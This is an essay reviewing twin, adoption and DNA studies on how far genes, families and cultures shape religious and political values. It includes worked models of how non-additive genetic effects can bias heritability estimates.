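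Non-additive genetic effects cause the opposite error. As Byrnes explains in *Heritability: Five Battles*, fraternal twins share about half of their genetic variants but only about a quarter of their pairs of variants. An effect that depends on a particular pair therefore makes identical twins much more alike than fraternal ones. Suppose the true shares for some value are 0.30 for additive effects, 0.20 for effects of pairs, 0.15 for the shared environment and 0.35 for everything else. Identical twins will correlate at 0.65 and fraternal twins at 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.35. The standard formulas then give 0.60 for additive effects (A) and 0.05 for the shared environment (C), which is a third of its true value. A low estimate for the shared environment is therefore weak evidence that families don't matter, unless adoption studies also find a small effect.

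### Affiliation and inclination

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, compared twins in a large American sample and added results from Australia. They concluded that genes play an important role in political attitudes and ideology but a more modest one in party identification. Khan, in *A political animal in the genes*, presents data from Hatemi and McDermott's review that show the same difference between ideology and party. The shared environment strongly affects which party people identify with but affects their general ideology much less. In a 1990 study of twins and their parents, Eaves, Martin and Heath found that the shared environment also strongly affects religious affiliation.

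The political scientist Hatemi wrote in 2010 that genes have a modest effect on which party people choose but a strong effect on the intensity of their attachment to it. *Heritability of partisan attachment* estimates the heritability of that intensity at almost half.

Perhaps people inherit the inclination behind a value and learn its object from their families. The innate-reward account explains this easily. If a Methodist service and a Catholic one offer much the same company, music and consolation, a person who enjoys these things has little reason to leave the church they grew up in, while a person who doesn't may stop going to church. Alford and colleagues suggest another possibility, that genes affect how flexible people's attitudes are more than which attitudes they hold. One person might be disposed to think that abortion is either always wrong or always acceptable, and another to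 think that it depends on the circumstances.

This division is too neat, partly because some of the contrast comes from how much homes differ. In a national sample, some children grow up Catholic, some Baptist and some without religion, so differences between homes explain much of the variation in affiliation. In a town where every family is Catholic, they would explain almost none. The few people who left the church might differ from their neighbors mainly in temperament, and affiliation could then be quite heritable.

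Genes also have some influence on which party people choose. This is unsurprising, since parties stand for different policies and people whose views clash with their parents' party have a reason to leave it. Identifying as liberal or conservative is also partly a matter of joining a side, yet its heritability is almost 60 percent in Hatemi and McDermott's chart.

Authoritarianism is a harder case because it is a broad inclination that parents do seem to pass on by example. Kandler and colleagues studied twins, their parents and their other siblings in 1,440 German families, which allowed them to separate influences that a classic twin study combines. They found that parents affected their children's authoritarianism through both the home and their genes. These influences overlapped, because parents who passed on genes for authoritarian views also tended to provide an authoritarian home. After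 correction for measurement error, this overlap accounted for 17 percent of the variation.

Kandler and colleagues found no significant effects of this kind for social dominance. They suggest that obedience and tradition are part of daily family life, while rivalry between groups mostly takes place outside it. If they are right, families can pass on an inclination as well as a label, as long as the household practices it. Because devout households practice their religion every week, families would then have more influence on devotion than the simple division implies.

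### Before and after leaving home

In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins of various ages. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the effect of the shared environment grew markedly. In the early twenties, genes had a sizable influence on the attitudes of twins who had left their parents' home, and this influence remained stable through adult life.

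*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a similar change in a study by Lindon Eaves and colleagues of people aged 9 to 75, in which a difference between identical and fraternal twins appeared only after the age of 20. The men in the study by Koenig and colleagues also rated how religious they had been when they were growing up. Genes accounted for only 12 percent of the variation in those ratings, and the shared environment accounted for 56 percent. Memory may exaggerate the contrast, because two brothers who remember going to the same church every week will probably give similar answers even if one of them was less religious.

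Heritability can rise without any change in the effects of genes, just as it fell for wearing earrings when men began to wear them. Suppose genes contribute 2 units of variance in some attitude at age 17, homes contribute 5, and everything else contributes 3. Heritability is then 20 percent. If the home's contribution falls to 1 after people move out, heritability rises to 2 out of 6, or 33 percent. A fall in the home's contribution cannot fully explain the rise for political attitudes if Hatemi and colleagues are right that the genetic contribution starts at zero.

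The age trend is less clear for other values. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Their results suggest that genes already contribute to differences in Schwartz's values at that age. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam note that children have recognizable value priorities in middle childhood, well before adolescence, when values form according to many theories. An eight-year-old may well have views on obeying rules or trying new things but is unlikely to have many on taxation. Genes could therefore affect general preferences early and political opinions only once people know enough to form them.

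The German study of authoritarianism contradicts the trend. Kandler and colleagues compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They had predicted that genetic variance would increase with age, but they found no significant change. Instead, the influence of environments that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings grew, from negligible at 15 to significant in the two older groups. The researchers think that twins may discuss politics more with each other, and with the same friends, once they are old enough to vote.

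This evidence also has weaknesses. The study measured each attitude with only four questions, and its three age groups were different people born in different years. The oldest group had only 281 complete pairs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in heritability. Still, the estimated genetic contribution to authoritarianism was about as large at 15 as at 27, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that genes have no effect on political values until people leave home.

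### Lifelong learning

Miller takes the rise in heritability with age as evidence against shard theory. He argues that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience determined the rest, genetic influence should fade as experience accumulates. For many behavioral traits it grows instead, and intelligence is the best-known example.

Byrnes replies that people need time to find the ways of living that suit their reward functions, like the girl who comes late to authoritarian ideas. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* he adds that what people learn depends on who they are with. A child who spends most of the day with her parents learns what is rewarding around them. She learns what is rewarding among friends when she is with friends, and what suits her in the wider world when she is an adult. This would explain why genetic influence on political attitudes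 appears when people leave home.

Miller's objection therefore fails, because innate rewards can make heritability rise with age. Other mechanisms can too. A genetically specified value might mature late. Cultural learning could also raise heritability if young adults with conservative leanings seek out conservative friends and news sources, which then make them more conservative. The age trend is mainly evidence against the idea that early experience permanently fixes people's values.

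Byrnes contrasts lifelong learning with the idea that children learn a pattern of thought or behavior and then keep it whatever happens. He accepts that some things work this way, such as regional accents, which usually survive a move to another part of the country, and some childhood phobias, which last into adulthood. A phobia may persist partly because someone who avoids dogs has few chances to learn that most dogs are harmless. Byrnes regards these cases as exceptions because adults move, change jobs and fall in love, which gives them many chances to discover ways of living that suit them better.

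One of his arguments for lifelong learning is that whole societies change their views. Opposition to gay marriage in the United States, for instance, fell steeply within a few decades. Such changes suggest that many adults revised their views, although some of the shift must have come from younger people replacing older ones. They are weak evidence about innate reward, because the average view can change without altering how people differ from one another.

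Evidence on how twins change with age is more relevant. Alford and colleagues cite research showing that identical twins who live apart as adults become more alike as they age. They compare this with the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland's 1961 observation that "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." Byrnes would expect this convergence, since twins with the same reward function should move toward the same way of life from different starting points.

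But the drift does not show up in *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, in which Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues surveyed 2,471 Danish twins three times over ten years. The twins were between about 20 and 39 at the start. Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, reports that genes affected the twins' initial views but had no detectable effect on how those views changed. The shared environment explained changes in social views, and both shared and non-shared environments explained changes in economic views. If people were still moving toward what suited their innate rewards, identical twins should have changed in more similar ways than fraternal twins.

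Byrnes could answer that most of the change is over by the mid-twenties, and that later changes are responses to new circumstances. That would fit Hatemi and colleagues' finding that genetic influence stays steady after early adulthood. Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues likewise found, in *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, that genes help keep social views stable over three or four years in Danish and American adults. But this answer makes lifelong learning hard to distinguish from learning that stops at about 25, because someone who keeps learning the same lesson will give the same survey answers as someone who no longer learns.

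The drift should be easier to find in the years just before and after people leave home. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood and measured their openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty and tends to go with liberal views. If that taste pulled people toward liberalism as they saw more of the world, the more open teenagers should have moved in that direction. But once the researchers knew a teenager's political views, the openness score did not significantly improve their prediction of that person's views a few years later. A personality questionnaire is only a rough substitute for a measure of innate reward, and other rewards could still be at work, but a taste for novelty was one of the more obvious candidates.

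## People with similar genes in different families and countries

Most twin studies compare people who grew up in the same home, so they provide little evidence about what the same genes would lead to in a different one. Adoption studies can help because identical twins are sometimes adopted into separate homes, and adopted children regularly grow up with unrelated parents. On the innate-reward account, identical twins start life with nearly the same reward function, so researchers can use pairs who grew up apart to test how reliably similar rewards lead to similar values.

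"Similar values" can mean several things. Suppose the woman who goes to Mass every Sunday had an identical twin, and a Muslim family in Jakarta adopted that twin at birth. The sisters might have the same rank within their own societies, each being more devout than nine in ten of her neighbors. People in both cities might also put kindness above wealth on average, but that similarity between populations wouldn't be evidence about these sisters in particular. The sisters might also share a concrete commitment, such as a belief that Christ was divine, but they could disagree on most articles of faith even if they matched perfectly in rank.

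### Twins reared apart

Between 1979 and 1999, the psychologist Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested twins raised in separate homes. The study eventually included 137 pairs, 81 of them identical, according to *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (2017) by Nancy Segal, who worked on the project for nine years.

The arithmetic is simpler than for twins raised together. If the two homes are no more alike than any two homes, the shared environment drops out of the formulas:

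rMZA = A

rDZA = A/2

MZA and DZA stand for identical and fraternal twins reared apart. The correlation between identical twins reared apart directly estimates heritability, without any subtraction or doubling that would magnify small errors. It also includes any non-additive genetic effects, which identical twins share.

In *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness*, Bouchard, McGue and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates two ways of being religious. Intrinsically religious people treat religion as an end in itself and agree, for example, that private prayer is important to them. Extrinsically religious people use it for something else, such as making friends at church. The sample had 35 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs. The identical twins had spent an average of five months together before being separated and had then lived apart for about 35 years.

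For intrinsic religiousness, the correlation was 0.37 in identical twins and 0.20 in fraternal twins, and the researchers' model gave a heritability of 43 percent. But there were so few pairs that the 95 percent confidence interval for the identical twins' correlation ran from 0.04 to 0.63.

For extrinsic religiousness, fraternal twins correlated at 0.38 and identical twins at only 0.24, the reverse of what genetic influence should produce. The model still gave a heritability of 39 percent because it assumes that twins reared apart share only genes, so it counts any resemblance as genetic, even when fraternal twins are more alike than identical twins. Bouchard and colleagues called this result "tentative at best."

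Other papers from the project give similar figures. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values* covers 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs reared apart, and attributes about half the variance on each of five measures of religious interest and belief to genes. Keller, Arvey and colleagues (1992), in *Work Values*, asked 23 identical and 20 fraternal pairs what they considered important in a job, and attributed an average of 40 percent of the variance to genes and 60 percent to environment and measurement error. McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues (1999), in *Authoritarianism revisited*, combined 39 identical and 38 fraternal pairs reared apart with more than 800 pairs raised together. They attributed about 50 percent of the variance in right-wing authoritarianism to genes and 35 percent to the non-shared environment. Apart from measurement error, either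 the shared environment or the tendency of like-minded people to marry each other could explain the rest.

These results agree with one another and with the studies of twins raised together, but they are not independent tests, because the twins raised apart came from the same small pool. Anything unusual about those twins would have affected every paper.

### How different the homes were

The formulas assume that separated identical twins grow up in uncorrelated family environments. Jay Joseph, a psychologist and longtime critic of twin research, points out in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart* (2022) that researchers can't otherwise credit genes with all of the twins' resemblance. His article is about intelligence, but the objection applies equally to values. If adoption agencies tend to send both twins to churchgoing families, the twins may both be religious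 for that reason.

Bouchard and colleagues checked for this by asking the twins how much their childhood homes had emphasized religion and morality. The answers of separated identical twins correlated at 0.32, so the homes did seem somewhat alike. This matters only if the emphasis at home affects adult religiousness. Among participants whom unrelated families had raised, the correlation between the two was just 0.10. The resemblance that similar homes could produce is the likeness of the homes multiplied by the square of the home's effect:

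0.32 × 0.10² ≈ 0.003

Among participants who grew up with biological relatives, the correlation between home and adult religiousness was 0.53. That figure is too high as a measure of the home's effect, because religious parents also pass on their genes. Even if we use it in the formula, similar homes would produce a correlation of only 0.09, about a quarter of the observed 0.37.

The check reduces the concern about religious homes, but it covers only one feature of a home and relies on what the twins remembered decades later. Separated twins also shared a womb, belong to the same generation and often come from the same country. The researchers adjusted the scores for age and sex, which solves part of this problem.

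Contact between the twins could also have made them alike, particularly since many received the religion questionnaire by mail after visiting Minnesota. If so, pairs who had spent more time together should have given more similar answers. Bouchard and colleagues found no such pattern in identical twins. Fraternal twins who had spent more time together were more similar in extrinsic religiousness, but this held only for time before the separation, and the researchers attributed the result to chance.

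Selection is harder to check. A pair could join the study only after someone discovered that both twins existed, and twins who look and act alike are easier to discover. Adoption agencies also try to avoid very poor or violent homes, and a narrower range of homes makes heritability look higher.

### Adopted children and their parents

Ordinary adoptees are much easier to find than separated twins, and they allow a more direct test of how parents' upbringing affects children. Children can resemble their biological parents because of both genes and upbringing, but adoptive parents pass on no genes to the child. Suppose parents and children correlate at 0.40 on some attitude in biological families and at 0.15 in adoptive ones. If the two kinds of family are otherwise comparable, upbringing accounts for 0.15 of the correlation in biological families and genes for the other 0.25.

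The Minnesota researchers found little sign that upbringing affected authoritarianism. McCourt and colleagues found that answers to several questionnaires about the twins' childhood homes were related to authoritarianism in people who had grown up with biological relatives but not in adoptees. This is the same contrast as for religious homes, and it suggests that strict homes go with authoritarian children largely because parents and children share genes. The samples leave some room for doubt, however. With 127 people, as in the comparison of religious emphasis among adoptees, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.27.

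Bob Altemeyer, who devised the authoritarianism scale, instead found a correlation of 0.55 in 75 pairs of adoptive parents and their children, significantly higher than in biological families. Bouchard and colleagues, who report the figure, wondered whether it would be as high in an older sample, since family resemblance in attitudes tends to fall when children leave home.

A later study, *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, covers 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of seven political attitudes, both parents influenced their children through genes and through the environment they provided. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism. The parental environment had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism, which fits poorly with the idea that families supply only the party label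 and the inclination behind it comes from genes.

The innate-reward account can explain the genetic effects, and the cultural-learning account can explain the lasting influence of parents, but the study counts against a strong version of either. Adoptees still show the influence of their upbringing after they are free to live as they like. Byrnes could reply that people in their thirties are still exploring, or that many of them still see their parents often. A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* suggested a more basic reason why early influences might last. There are so many possible ways of living that someone who starts with one may not get to very different ones in a lifetime, even if nothing prevents it. If the commenter is right, two people with the same reward function could settle into different values and both be fairly content.

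Swedish adoption records cover both biological and adoptive parents, so researchers can compare their influence on the same person. In *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote. Perhaps people with a strong disposition to vote need little encouragement, while others vote only if their family makes a habit of it. Voting is an action, not a value, and the influence of biological parents includes the mother's pregnancy as well as genes. Still, the result suggests that the effects of genes and home do not always simply add together. The pattern may not be general, because in *Heritability: Five Battles* Byrnes cites an adoption study of education in which the two effects did add together.

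### One twin in South Korea, one in the United States

Adoptive families in one country still share laws, schools and television. Segal and the psychologist Yoon-Mi Hur studied a pair of identical twins who grew up in different countries, a case described in *Psychologists found a “striking” difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart* (Dolan, 2022). The twins were born in Seoul in 1974. At the age of two, one of them got lost while at a market with her grandmother and ended up in a hospital 100 miles away. Her family searched for her but never found her, and an American couple later adopted her. In 2018 she gave a DNA sample to a program that reunites Korean families and learned that she had a twin.

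By then the sisters were in their forties. Both were highly conscientious and emotionally stable, and they had nearly identical self-esteem. One was a government administrator and the other a cook, and both liked their jobs. Their values differed more. The American twin favored personal autonomy and equality, while her sister's answers reflected vertical collectivism, a combination of loyalty to the group and acceptance of hierarchy.

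One pair of twins is not enough evidence to conclude that genes set temperament and countries set values. Identical twins raised in the same home often disagree about values too, and a difference between these sisters that arose only by chance would still have matched the stereotypes of their two countries half the time. Their families also differed in ways that had little to do with nationality. The American home was stricter and more religious, with more conflict, and the Korean home was more supportive. The American twin had also suffered several concussions, which Segal and Hur suggest may help explain why she scored 16 points lower on an IQ test.

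However, this one pair is enough to show that the same genome does not guarantee the same values, if these questionnaires measure values at all. Estimating how much a country affects values would take many such pairs, and Segal says researchers need to look for more of them.

Immigrant families provide a larger sample but a less clean comparison. Fasching and Lelkes used surveys of second-generation immigrants from roughly 180 ethnic groups in 32 European countries. They argue that family structures from before industrialization instilled values such as respect for elders and trust in strangers, and that families have passed these values down ever since, affecting political attitudes today. Family differences evidently persist after a move to a new country. But these children received both their genes and their upbringing from the same parents, so the surveys alone cannot separate the two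 as the Korean twin's adoption did.

### What countries agree on

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for agreement between countries, though such comparisons usually emphasize differences. People in 63 nations rated how important each value was as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers grouped the answers into ten broad values and averaged them within each sample.

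In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) ranked first on average. Self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. About 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54 gave much the same order. In 83 percent of the samples, the correlation with the worldwide pattern was at least 0.80.

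A correlation of 0.80 is a lot of agreement, but it leaves room for differences that people would notice. A country that ranked tradition fourth instead of ninth and otherwise kept the worldwide order would still have a rank correlation of 0.82 with that order, although daily life there could be very different. The values are also abstract, so two people who both put benevolence first may disagree about whether it requires them to arrange a daughter's marriage or to let her choose.

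People everywhere may rank kindness above power because human reward functions are broadly alike. Another explanation, from Schwartz and Bardi, is that a group needs its members to cooperate in order to last, so it has good reason to teach children kindness and discourage the pursuit of power. Both explanations could be true, and the survey does not distinguish between them.

Twin studies cannot show how much values depend on innate reward either, because heritability measures only how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. The number of arms has almost no heritability for this reason, even though genes are why people have two. Similarly, if every human had exactly the same innate reward for helping family members, that reward could be the main source of benevolence and still contribute nothing to heritability. Twin studies might therefore miss the values that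 depend most on innate reward.

### When a country changes its mind

A population's average views can also change quickly, as American opinion on gay marriage did. Gene frequencies barely change within a few decades, and the adults who changed their minds still had the same genes.

Other countries changed at different speeds or in different directions. Surveys in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 show that values grew further apart worldwide, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, while neighboring countries became more alike. Wealth per person rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong.

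None of this conflicts with high heritability. Suppose four people rate their approval of same-sex marriage at 1, 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and twenty years later each has moved up by 3 points, to 4, 6, 8 and 10. The number who score above 5 has risen from one to three. If their twins also moved up by 3 points, the correlations between twins stay the same, because a correlation depends only on how far each person is from the average. A researcher who ran the same twin study before and after the change would get the same heritability both times.

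The twin and adoption evidence is therefore mainly about how people rank relative to their compatriots. It gives good reason to think that someone who is more devout or more authoritarian than most would still tend to be so if they had grown up in another home in the same country. It doesn't show that averages stay stable or that people's concrete commitments last. Opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly, which is strong evidence that genes don't fix people's position on it, though they may make some people readier than others to accept it. The speed of the change doesn't favor the innate-reward account over the cultural-learning account. People may have found the new view more rewarding once they had openly gay friends, or they may have adopted it because everyone around them did.

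A twin study also cannot predict what would happen in surroundings that none of its participants experienced. Byrnes limits his claims about the small effect of upbringing to the usual range of homes in developed countries, leaving out severe poverty, abuse and neglect. He believes that even height is less heritable in countries where many people are malnourished. Similarly, most research on the heritability of religiousness comes from countries more religious than those of northern Europe, according to *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society*, which surveyed Danish twins for that reason. Where hardly anyone goes to church, a questionnaire about God could miss people drawn to a choir or a political cause by the same innate rewards that draw people elsewhere to religion.

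## What twin correlations cannot tell apart: a worked model

Twin studies measure resemblance, but the three accounts of where values come from are about causes, and different causes can produce the same resemblance. An invented population can show this because we decide how everyone in it gets their values. Suppose that genes in this population specify no values and affect only how much people enjoy singing in company, while experience teaches people how much to care about their parish.

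### One reward weight

Give each person a reward weight *w*, which is their enjoyment of singing with others compared with the average. It has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it correlates at 0.8 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins. The weight accounts for 60 percent of the variance in attachment to the parish, *v*. The other 40 percent comes from experiences that twins do not share, *e*, such as meeting a kind priest or a dull one:

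v = √0.6 · w + √0.4 · e

Twins resemble each other in *v* only because they resemble each other in *w*, so their correlations are

rMZ = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

rDZ = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The standard formulas then give A = 2(0.48 − 0.24) = 0.48, C = 2(0.24) − 0.48 = 0 and E = 0.52. A researcher would correctly report that attachment to the parish is 48 percent heritable and that the shared home makes no difference.

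In a second hypothetical population, genes act directly on attachment to the parish. Additive genetic effects account for 48 percent of the variance, and individual experience accounts for the rest. Identical twins again correlate at 0.48 and fraternal twins at 0.24. Recruiting more twins could not distinguish the two populations, because their true correlations are the same. The cultural-learning account also fits these correlations if *w* is sociability that leads people to copy the parishioners they meet.

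We also can't tell from the correlations how much the value depends on reward. The value's heritability is 0.48 whether the weight is 80 percent heritable and explains 60 percent of the variation in the value, or is 50 percent heritable and explains 96 percent of it.

### Two weights multiplied

A value may depend on several settings of the brain, and their effects need not add up. Take attachment to a church with loud, crowded revival meetings. Let *w₁* be how strongly a person reacts to noise and crowds, and *w₂* how much they like being excited, with 0 as the average for both. People who react strongly and like excitement love the meetings, while those who react strongly and dislike it stay away. People who react weakly but crave excitement get bored. Those who react weakly and dislike excitement are comfortable there, because the noise hardly stirs them. The simplest formula with this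 pattern is

v = w₁ × w₂

Suppose the two weights are independent of each other, and each correlates at 0.8 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins, as before. Leave out any further effect of experience. The twin correlations for the product are then the products of the correlations:

rMZ = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

rDZ = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The formulas now give A = 0.96, C = −0.32 and E = 0.36. A share of variance cannot be negative, so the negative C is a sign that the formulas do not apply. The true genetic share is 0.64, and all of it comes from combinations of genes, so the additive share, which A is supposed to measure, is zero.

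Researchers sometimes ignore this warning. In *Heritability: Five Battles*, Byrnes criticizes McGue and Lykken's 1992 twin study of divorce for reporting a shared-environment effect of zero without mentioning non-additive effects, even though the fraternal correlation was much less than half the identical one. One remedy is to add a fourth term, *D*, for non-additive effects, but two twin correlations are not enough to estimate both *C* and *D*. Byrnes therefore recommends first estimating the effect of the home from adoption studies.

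Testing DNA variants one at a time would not reveal the genetic influence either. Suppose a variant raises *w₁* by 0.1. It raises attachment by 0.1 in someone whose *w₂* is 1 and lowers it by 0.1 in someone whose *w₂* is −1. Since *w₂* averages zero, these effects cancel, and carriers are on average no more attached to the church than anyone else. The same is true of every other variant, so a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of a person's variants, would not predict attachment however large the sample.

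The cancellation is complete only if both weights average exactly zero. If both averaged a quarter of a standard deviation above zero, a perfect additive score would predict about 9 percent of the variance. If they averaged a full standard deviation above zero, it would predict 53 percent.

### Byrnes's two steps

Byrnes thinks something like this happens in real people. He proposes that genes have roughly additive effects on many underlying traits, including brain settings, and that outcomes such as personality and divorce depend non-linearly on those traits. A person might dislike an activity because it is too stimulating or not stimulating enough. People can divorce because they had affairs or because depression wore down the marriage. Some people seek company because they want to be loved, and others because they want to be feared.

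Geneticists call a non-additive effect between genes epistasis, and they usually look for it in biochemistry, for example in two genes that contribute to the same protein complex. The interactions Byrnes describes don't require the genes to interact biochemically. In his hypothetical example, thrill-seeking and weak bones multiply to cause sports injuries. One gene might act in an embryo's brain and another in a teenager's ankles, yet the effect of each on injuries would depend on the other.

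If 1,000 variants affect the taste for thrills and another 1,000 affect bone strength, they form a million pairs, each with a tiny effect. Byrnes concludes that a failed search for particular interactions is weak evidence against his proposal. He is right, but this also makes the proposal hard to refute, so the case for it has to come from comparing how much closer and more distant relatives resemble each other.

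### The gap for personality

Byrnes's proposal has the most to explain when it comes to personality traits. In *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) put the heritability of these traits at 30 to 60 percent in twin and family studies, while SNP heritability is only about 10 percent. They give three possible reasons for the gap: DNA studies miss rare variants, assume that genetic effects add up, and often rely on very short questionnaires. They also note that identical twins are often more than twice as alike in personality as fraternal twins, which is rare for other traits and does not fit a purely additive model.

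Byrnes cites a family study of neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, in which identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49 but ordinary siblings at only 0.07 to 0.14. He attributes most of the missing heritability of personality and mental health to non-additive effects, and that of height, blood pressure and probably IQ to the limits of DNA studies. Depressive episodes are an exception among mental health traits, since he finds little sign of non-additive effects on them.

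Rare variants now look like a poor explanation for neuroticism. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated people in Britain. For 34 traits, mostly bodily ones, the variants they measured accounted for an average of 88 percent of the additive heritability estimated from relatives in the same database, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. The estimated heritability of neuroticism was 18.5 percent from DNA and 21.2 percent from relatives, a difference well within the margin of error.

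Relatives share even the rarest family variants, so if such variants made neuroticism much more heritable, the estimate from relatives should have been much higher than the one from DNA. Instead, both are about half the estimate from identical twins. The remaining gap must come from non-additive effects, something unusual about twins, or differences between the studies.

A rough calculation shows that Byrnes's explanation could work. If the correlation for identical twins is 0.45 and the additive share is 0.185, the other 0.265 could come from interactions between pairs of genes. Siblings would then share half of the additive part and a quarter of the interaction part, giving a correlation of about 0.16. That is slightly above the observed range for siblings but within the range of 0.12 to 0.19 observed for parents and children.

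This pattern is less clear for values. In the German study of authoritarianism, the correlation for fraternal twins was well over half that for identical twins, though parents' similarity to each other and the twins' shared surroundings could be hiding non-additive effects. Still, extending Byrnes's explanation from personality to political values relies mostly on analogy.

### Are the twin estimates too high?

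The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of about two. Gusev compares three ways of estimating heritability from DNA, used in Iceland, in Britain and on customers of the testing company 23andMe. Each gives an average of about 30 percent across traits, while twin studies of similar traits give 50 to 60 percent.

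One of these methods, sibling regression, matters especially for Byrnes's proposal. Some pairs of full siblings share closer to 45 percent of their varying DNA and others closer to 55, and researchers test whether the pairs who share more are also more alike. In the model with two multiplied weights, siblings who share a fraction *s* of their DNA have weights that correlate at 0.8*s*, so their values correlate at 0.64*s*². That is 0.130 for pairs who share 45 percent and 0.194 for pairs who share 55 percent. Dividing the difference of 0.064 by the 0.10 difference in shared DNA gives a heritability of 0.64. Sibling regression therefore recovers the whole genetic effect, none of which an additive score captures.

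The Icelandic method mostly compares people from different families and largely misses interactions. Gusev infers that interactions contribute little, because this method gives the same average heritability as sibling regression. But the two studies covered mostly different traits, and averaging could hide large interactions in a few of them. Gusev gives body mass index as a possible example. Its heritability is 39 to 55 percent by sibling regression, but 29 to 34 percent by methods that miss interactions.

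Some behavioral traits show a similar difference. *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* (2025) reports a sibling-regression heritability of 34 percent for starting to smoke, twice the 17 percent that Wainschtein and colleagues found for having ever smoked. For type 2 diabetes, the two studies gave nearly the same figures, 43 and 40 percent. Byrnes would predict a larger gap for a behavior than for a bodily disease, although the studies sampled different populations, and sibling regression also includes the effects of very rare variants and some interactions with the environment.

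The same sibling study estimated a heritability of 0.48 ± 0.13 for whether people prefer to talk or listen. This questionnaire item is the closest thing to a test of Byrnes's explanation for personality, and its heritability is as high as a typical twin estimate. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that twin studies overstate the heritability of personality by a factor of two, but the margin of error is wide and one item cannot represent all of personality.

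Twins might also exaggerate their similarities and differences when they fill in questionnaires. Suppose a trait is 40 percent heritable with purely additive effects, so that the true correlations are 0.40 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. If identical twins overstate their likeness and fraternal twins describe themselves by contrast with each other, the measured correlations might be 0.45 and 0.12. The formulas would then give A = 0.66 and C = −0.21, even without interactions between genes. *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality traits* (Live Science, 2026) reports a similar suggestion from Michel Nivard, a co-author of the largest DNA study of personality so far, who thinks that twins may rate themselves as alike for reasons unrelated to genes.

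Ratings by other people are a partial check. *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction Are Higher* combined people's own answers with those of someone who knew them. It estimated a heritability of about 40 percent from parents, children, siblings and more distant relatives, compared with about 26 percent in typical studies of self-reports. Measurement error may therefore explain much of the apparent gap between estimates from twins and those from other relatives. But better measurement also raises twin estimates, so it might narrow the gap without closing it.

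Family circumstances can inflate DNA estimates of genetic influence, since parents who pass on certain variants may also provide a certain kind of home. In a Norwegian study of more than 44,000 families, children's genes seemed to explain 31 percent of the variation in school test results, but the figure fell to 22 percent when researchers took the parents' genes into account (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, 2026, *The MoBa cohort study provides a clearer picture of how genes influence our lives*). Live Science reports that genetic effects on personality are the same within families as between unrelated people. Political and religious values may behave more like school results, because parents influence their children's values and tend to marry people who share their own.

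### Turkheimer's pins

Turkheimer doubts that any of these estimates will lead to an explanation. In *a speculative explanation of the eab*, Turkheimer compares a life to a ball bouncing down through a board of pins into one of the bins at the bottom. Many pins affect the chance that the ball lands in the bin marked "divorce", but none is a cause of divorce in particular. *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability* calls the resulting resemblance between relatives "outcome heritability" and contrasts it with conditions such as Huntington's disease, which correspond to a recognizable genetic system.

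Turkheimer also expects resemblance to fall steeply as relatives become more distant, with identical twins far more alike than a straight line fitted to the other relatives would predict. He declines to call this epistasis, because the data show only that people with more similar genes are more alike. The model with two multiplied weights has the same steep curve, with correlations of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 for people who share all, half, a quarter and an eighth of their varying DNA.

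Turkheimer goes further and concludes that "individual differences in complex human characteristics do not, in general, have causes". A reader objected that this does not follow from our inability to trace the effects of single genes or events. The model supports the reader, since every difference in it has two causes, and a search for single variants would find neither. Byrnes similarly objects that if development were as tangled as Turkheimer describes, we would expect fewer traits to be mostly additive and identical twins raised in different cities to be less alike. Turkheimer could still be right in practice if there are thousands of relevant settings, because nobody could then identify each one. Byrnes's more hopeful view depends on there being few enough to identify.

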